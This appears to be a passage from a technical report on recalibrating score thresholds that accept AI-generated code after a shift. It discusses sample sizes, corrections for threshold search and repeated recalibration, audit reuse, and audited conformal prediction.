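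The plan has to be fixed before testing starts. Suppose an operator tests 45 programs, sees one failure, adds 32 more in the hope of meeting the requirement for 77, and later extends the sample to 105. A threshold with a true error rate of 5% would pass at one of these three points about 18% of the time, although it would pass any single test at most 10% of the time.

Searching for a threshold on the same data also takes more programs, because each candidate threshold gets only part of δ. The binary search by Jeong and colleagues divides δ by the number of steps, which is ten for 1,000 calibration problems. The table shows how many accepted programs are needed if none of them fail.

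| Choice of threshold | δ for each test | 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, chosen in advance | 10% | 45 | 230 |
| Binary search in ten steps | 1% | 90 | 459 |
| 50 candidates with Bonferroni's correction | 0.2% | 122 | 619 |

At an acceptance rate of 0.337, getting 90 accepted programs takes about 268 problems. The operator can often avoid needing this many by choosing a promising threshold on old data or part of the new sample, then testing only that threshold on the remaining new problems.

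The baseline method in experiments by Salem and colleagues tries 100 thresholds and applies the full δ of 5% to each one, without correcting for the search. The error rate on test questions exceeded its 10% limit in 9% to 11% of trials. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions, but an exact binomial bound for a fixed threshold is valid for a set of any size. The uncorrected search is a more likely cause. Chance variation in the test questions probably also contributed, since a threshold with a true error rate below 10% can exceed 10% on a small test set.

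A separate guarantee for each kind of problem requires even more tested problems. With five kinds and an overall δ of 10%, each kind gets 2%, so the operator needs 77 accepted programs without failures for each kind, or 385 in total. The system may also accept fewer programs. When Salem and colleagues required guarantees for every group of science questions, the share of questions that Qwen3-4B answered fell from 84.9% to 47.8%. They attribute about 10.6 points of this drop to dividing δ, and the rest to the way their method calibrates the groups.

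### Keeping the new guarantee valid

These calculations assume that the tested problems are independent draws from the distribution the system now faces. The operator should therefore select current requests at random, as in the audits described earlier, rather than choosing those with convenient tests.

If recalibration might lower the threshold, the sample also has to include withheld programs, which audits of accepted code leave out. A random sample of all generated programs can be used to raise or lower the threshold.

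Audits that raised an alarm are a poor basis for the new threshold. Some of them come from before the shift, so using them all can understate the current error rate. If 200 audited programs had an error rate of 4.8% before the shift and the next 43 had a rate of 16% after it, the rate for all 243 would be about 6.8%. Keeping only the latest audits tends to overstate the error rate, because an alarm is more likely to sound during an unlucky run of failures.

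Reusing audits to test a new threshold is unsafe if the operator also picks the threshold from them. A threshold just above the highest-scoring failure will have no observed failures, whatever its true error rate. The usual binomial bound does not account for this choice, or for the alarm determining when testing stopped. Reusing the audits therefore requires a bound that is valid at any stopping time and a correction for the number of thresholds considered. A simpler method is to pick the threshold from the old audits and test it on a fresh sample.

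The loss from using separate calibration data may be small. In a method by Salem and colleagues, the thresholds for small groups determine which questions are left for larger groups. Using separate calibration questions for the two levels, instead of reusing the same ones, lowered the share of science questions answered by 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

Repeated recalibration also adds up. If each new threshold has a 10% chance of being too lenient, and the calibration samples are independent, the chance that at least one of ten thresholds is too lenient is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To keep the total chance below δ, the operator can give the j-th calibration an allowance of

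δ / (j(j + 1)).

Each of these terms equals δ(1/j − 1/(j + 1)), so neighbouring terms cancel when they are added, and the total never exceeds δ. The operator doesn't need to know how many recalibrations there will be. If the original calibration counts as the first, the requirements with δ at 10% are as follows:

| Calibration | Allowance | Accepted programs without failures, 5% limit | Accepted programs without failures, 1% limit |
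|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 59 | 299 |
| 2nd | 1.67% | 80 | 408 |
| 3rd | 0.83% | 94 | 477 |
| 10th | 0.09% | 137 | 697 |

The number of programs required grows slowly, and the tenth calibration needs little more than twice as many as the first. The operator can then be 90% confident that every threshold is within its limit for the problems the operator sampled from. This does not protect against a shift between calibrations. An operator who wants 90% confidence only in each threshold separately can use the full δ every time.

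### What a small tested sample can add

A few hundred tested problems can improve the score as well as the threshold. Audited conformal prediction, the method by Zhou and colleagues, uses part of the sample to train an audit model that predicts where an old classifier will fail. It uses the rest to set the threshold.

With two classes, the method replaces the classifier's confidence with the audit model's estimate of the chance that the label is right. For example, if the classifier labels an image "tumour" with 95% confidence but the audit model estimates a 70% chance that this is right, the method uses 70% for "tumour" and 30% for "no tumour". This makes the prediction set more likely to include both labels when the classifier is unreliable.

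Ordinary recalibration on the same sample also reaches the overall coverage target, but the audit model improves coverage on difficult inputs. Zhou and colleagues tested this on tissue images, 90% of which came from the hospital where the classifier was trained and 10% from another. With 200 to 2,000 tested images, all the methods reached 90% coverage overall, but with ordinary recalibration the prediction sets left out the correct label too often on images where the classifier was unreliable. The audited versions improved coverage on those images with sets of similar size. Retraining the classifier on the same small samples produced overly large sets.

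One version also guarantees coverage separately for inputs that the audit model considers reliable and unreliable. The guarantee for inputs that are truly unreliable is weaker if the audit model sorts some of them wrongly. Suppose 20% of inputs are truly unreliable and the audit model puts 2% of all inputs in the wrong group. With a 90% target, the theorem guarantees coverage of at least

90% − 1.1 × 2%/20% = 79%

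for the unreliable inputs.

Zhou and colleagues did not test code, but for generated programs the audit model's prediction could serve as a new score, perhaps one that reflects which library calls now fail. A small sample may not be enough both to train the model and to test the threshold against a strict error limit. If an operator uses half of 200 tested problems for training and the system accepts 34% of the rest, only 34 accepted programs remain to test the threshold, fewer than the 45 needed for a 5% limit even if none of them fail.

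### Until the new threshold is ready

If the team planned the change, it can keep using the old model, prompt and library version while it calibrates the new ones. It can't do this after an alarm or a change in users' requests, so people have to write or review the affected kinds of code, or all code if the team doesn't know which kinds are affected. If they also run trusted tests on a random sample of that code, the team can use the results to calibrate the new threshold.

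Raising the threshold without testing is an unreliable stopgap, because the highest-scoring programs may all call the same outdated function.

The waiting time depends on how many requests arrive. A team with 50 requests a day collects 134 problems in about three days and 683 in about two weeks. If the problems change substantially within those two weeks, the sample for a 1% limit will be partly out of date. The team then has to accept a looser limit, which needs fewer tests, or keep having people check the code.
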